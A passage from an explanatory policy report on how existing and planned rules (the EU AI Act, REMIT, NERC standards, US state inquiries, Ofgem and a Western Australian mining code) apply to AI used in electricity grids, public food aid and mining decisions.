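| Western Australia's code for autonomous mining | Safe design, testing and controlled access | Mines | Guidance since 2015 |

### The EU's category for infrastructure

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list of such uses is exhaustive. (AI built into some regulated products can qualify separately.)

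Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage the risks, document the design, test for accuracy and make the system log its own operation. Companies that use these systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months. A large company that breaks these rules could be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that people be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, reject or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be made aware of automation bias. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act doesn't ban full automation, and that oversight can include built-in limits the system can't override. A program too fast for anyone to interrupt could therefore comply. Article 14 also doesn't set a test that overseers must pass, such as finding a minimum share of planted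 errors.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them by 16 months, the National Law Review reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that would check compliance. Under the regulation, companies also no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but they must take measures to support their learning.

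Older systems may be exempt for longer. The amendment also clarified the scope of the Act's grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under the grace period, most systems already on the market before the deadline must meet the duties only if their design changes significantly. A grid company that installed a high-risk system in November 2027 could use it unchanged for years without meeting them.

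### Does software that saves money count?

The Act gives a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud-computing centre as one example of a safety component. A program that cools the same building as cheaply as possible is harder to classify, because its failure could also damage equipment.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system could qualify if it was meant to prevent or reduce a danger, or if its failure could create one, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. A program that only minimises the cost of dispatch might qualify under the second test if its mistakes could cut off a hospital. Even so, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the infrastructure category as narrow, because a system must meet several conditions at once.

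The July amendment narrowed the category. Whether a system has a safety function now depends on what its provider intends it to do, and the European Union excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. Most allocation software fits that description. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* advises providers to check whether their systems still count as safety components. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) predates the amendment and acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

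Whether a system counts as high-risk may depend heavily on the word "solely". Suppose a learned model dispatches two power plants as cheaply as possible while keeping a line below 100 MW. A provider that sells it as a way to cut costs has a good argument that it isn't high-risk. If the provider also advertises that it prevents overloads that could start fires, the argument is much weaker, even though the model and the danger if it fails are the same.

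A provider could also leave the line's safety to a separate shield. If the shield is a simple rule written by an engineer, it may not count as AI, while the learned model has no stated safety function. The European Commission wants to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting up a system, so it would judge linked AI systems, such as AI agents that act together, by their combined purpose. But this wouldn't stop providers if the combined purpose was still only to save money.

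Many optimisers may be outside the Act simply because they don't count as AI. In guidelines from February 2025, the Commission excluded some conventional mathematical optimisation from its definition of AI. EUPHEMIA, which runs Europe's electricity auction, maximises economic surplus and probably isn't covered on either ground, even though its decisions are among the hardest in the energy market for a person to judge.

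### When a public authority decides who gets food

Food aid fits more easily into another high-risk category, which covers AI that public authorities use to decide who can receive essential public assistance, or to reduce or withdraw it. The Act doesn't name food aid, but a ration card for poor families would probably count as such assistance.

If Telangana's system had been in the EU, officials couldn't have avoided the category by saying that a person made the final decision, because under the Commission's draft, adding a person doesn't change a system's classification. Systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt, but not if they profile people, and combining records to judge a household's wealth would probably count as profiling.

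Togo's Novissi programme would probably be covered too, because it estimated, on behalf of a government, how poor individual phone users were. 412 Food Rescue's matching program probably wouldn't be, because it ranks organisations and because a charity deciding for itself isn't acting for a public authority. For the second reason, a private food bank could use AI to rank hungry families without being covered, although a mistake would hurt a family as much as one made by a public authority.

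The EU AI Act will give people affected by many high-risk decisions a right to an explanation. A family refused public food aid could use this right. The Act excludes decisions in the infrastructure category, however, so a household that lost power because of an AI system couldn't use it to find out why.

*Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by datalawgy, lists 2 August 2030 as a final deadline for public authorities to bring older high-risk systems into compliance, so the protection could come late.

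Other European laws already offer some protection. The EU's data-protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that even a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so having a person make the final decision may not avoid the rule. Human-rights law can also apply, but a ruling can take years. The law behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined official databases to flag possible welfare fraud, had been in force since 2014 when a court stopped the government from using the system in February 2020 because it violated people's right to a private life.

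### Rules for trading programs

Energy traders already have duties under REMIT, the EU's regulation against abuse in wholesale energy markets. A 2024 revision defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer sets details such as an order's timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. The definition applies whether or not the program uses AI, so it covers even a forty-line battery optimiser, but it excludes programs that only pass on orders.

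Companies must test and monitor their trading systems, limit what those systems can trade, and plan for failures. They must also notify their national regulator and ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, and keep records for five years. The national regulator can ask how a strategy works and how the company tested it.

Suppose an error in units makes a battery's program offer 10,000 MWh instead of 10. A limit on volume should stop the offer. It wouldn't detect that five owners were competing less because they used the same supplier's software. Each owner could meet its own duties, and the regulator would have to compare all five to see a pattern like the one Eschenbaum found in Australia.

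The main American rule on market manipulation covers fraud. In 2013 a JPMorgan subsidiary agreed to pay $410 million after the federal energy regulator, FERC, accused it of designing bids to collect excessive payments in California and the Midwest. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) warns that using similar AI models could lead to allegations of collusion even if the models coordinated by accident. Proving a violation would be harder, because FERC has to show that someone acted knowingly or recklessly, and there might be no such person if two programs had separately learned to stop undercutting each other.

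### NERC's rules about results

Under NERC's standards for North America's grids, operators are responsible for the state of the grid, whatever tools they use. An operator of high-voltage lines must assess the grid at least every 30 minutes and keep it within its limits. Following an AI system's advice wouldn't excuse a violation, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The penalty depends partly on whether the company reported the violation itself and had a compliance programme, according to Mondaq.

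A blackout on 8 September 2011 cut off about 2.7 million customers in the south-western United States and Mexico. Investigators found that software at the Imperial Irrigation District had already shown that losing one transformer would overload another, but the operators weren't watching the results. The utility was responsible for failing to act on the software's correct result, and later agreed to a $12 million penalty, most of which it could spend on improving reliability.

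Some of NERC's standards also apply to the tools themselves. Grid operators must have a way to detect that their alarm software has failed. In 2003, an undetected failure of this kind left FirstEnergy's operators unaware of the danger. Other standards control access to important computers and changes to them. Mondaq notes that companies may struggle to meet these standards with AI models that change often. A company that retrained a model every night might have 365 changes a year to assess.

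These standards protect reliability, so a schedule that supplies power reliably but costs 10 per cent more than necessary can comply with all of them. They apply only to companies registered with NERC, which most data centres are not.

### US states begin asking questions

State regulators have started by trying to learn where utilities use AI. On 24 March 2026, Arizona opened an inquiry into AI in the daily running of energy and water systems (Arizona Corporation Commission, *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry*, 2026). Utilities have to explain how they use AI in planning, forecasting, storm response and buying equipment (EEPower, *Arizona’s AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove*, 2026). As of August, no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on the subject.

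New York went further on 17 September by ordering utilities to report on their AI twice a year. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* reports that the state wants to know what type of AI utilities use and how they use it, and will use the answers to decide what future regulations it needs. The order covers gas, water and electricity (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). The first reports are due within 60 days, around 16 November, so they can't yet show how widely utilities use AI.

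In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state's utility regulator for a similar investigation. They cited statements by the energy companies Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools (Keller, 2026, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*). They want details of each system, including its suppliers and the level of human oversight (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*). The petition gives utilities no new duties unless the regulator acts on it.

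An inventory will be useful only if it records how each system affects decisions. Two utilities could both report "machine learning for demand forecasting", even though one sends the forecast straight to its dispatch program and the other has an engineer review it first. Regulators could ask what each system can change without approval, what it is set to minimise or maximise, and how often staff reject its output.

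### Guidance on control rooms and mines

In December 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies in several countries published principles for using AI in industrial control systems. The agencies recommend testing AI before connecting it to live equipment, keeping people involved in important decisions and designing systems to fail safely. They also advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. This advice fits the evidence on AI agents well, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

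Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, published guidance on AI in May 2025. It asks companies to consider safety, security, fairness and environmental sustainability, and to match their precautions to the risk. The guidance adds no licence conditions, so if an AI system harms customers, Ofgem would normally have to show that the company broke an existing duty.

Western Australia's 2015 code of practice for autonomous mining covers the design and testing of driverless equipment, staff training, and controls on who can enter the areas where it operates. The code itself isn't compulsory, and a mine can use another method that is at least as safe. But mines have a legal duty to protect workers as far as reasonably practicable, and the code helps to show what that involves. The code is about preventing injuries, so it doesn't require a mine to show that its trucks go to the right shovels.

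### Is existing law enough?

The best argument for relying on existing law is that many failures don't involve AI. A simple counting rule disconnected the data centres in July 2024, and faulty forecasting data made Australian generators appear unavailable in 2025. A law limited to AI might not have covered either failure. NERC's standards apply equally to a learned model, an optimiser and a human operator, so nobody has to decide which of them counts as AI.

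Liability works less well when a disaster is rare and very expensive. Suppose a learned controller saves a grid company $2 million a year but adds a 1 per cent annual chance of a blackout that would cost the public $1 billion. The expected cost to the public is $10 million a year. If the company would pay only $20 million in fines and claims after a blackout, its own expected cost is $200,000 a year, so it still profits from using the controller. A duty to test the controller before using it could prevent this.

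It can also be hard to establish who is liable. Mondaq suggests that victims might sue the AI supplier for a defective product or the power company for poor testing and oversight. The company's insurance may exclude losses caused by AI.

Rules that apply only to AI can give companies a reason to describe an AI system as a cost-saving tool, or to replace it with conventional software that is just as hard to judge. The duties could instead depend on what a program can do. For instance, a company might have to show that it can evaluate any program able to move 100 MW without human approval, whether or not the program uses AI.

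For electricity grids, the law already makes someone responsible for keeping the power on. Regulators mainly lack information about the software and a way to examine it before it fails. The case for AI-specific duties is stronger in public food aid, because a family that has lost its ration card can rarely afford to find out how a program made the decision, let alone prove it wrong.

### Food and mineral decisions with no such rule

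Sharma and Pursiainen note that the EU counts food production, processing and distribution as critical in a 2022 directive on keeping essential services running. But food isn't in the AI Act's infrastructure category, so a large food distributor may have to prepare for a cyberattack without having to show that its ordering software sends food to the right places.

| Decision | Nearest rules | What they leave open |
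|---|---|---|
| How much fresh food a shop orders | Food safety law | Waste and empty shelves |
| Which shop gets food first in a shortage | Resilience rules for some large companies | Which towns matter most |
| Which charity gets surplus food | Food safety and charity law | Whether the ranking is fair |
| Where to drill and what to dig | Permits and rules on reporting ore reserves | Whether another plan would be better |
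| Which shovel a truck goes to | Mine safety law | Wasted time and fuel |
| What a mineral would cost without market distortions | Law on the tariffs or contracts that use the estimate | Whether the estimate is right |

Existing rules can still make someone responsible for part of a decision. Mining companies listed in Australia or Canada, for example, must base their published ore reserves on the work of a qualified expert, whatever software the expert used. This protects investors from exaggerated claims, but it doesn't protect people living near the mine from a plan that gives almost no weight to clean-up costs 30 years away.

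Many of these gaps do little harm. A shop that orders too much salad loses its own money and can order less the next day. A gap matters more when the people harmed have no alternative, such as residents of a town with one food shop or a family that depends on a food bank.

The US plan for mineral reference prices could create another case. If a tariff depended on one of these estimated prices, an importer might challenge the tariff in court. The judge could check whether officials had followed the law and used sound data, but not whether the estimate was right.
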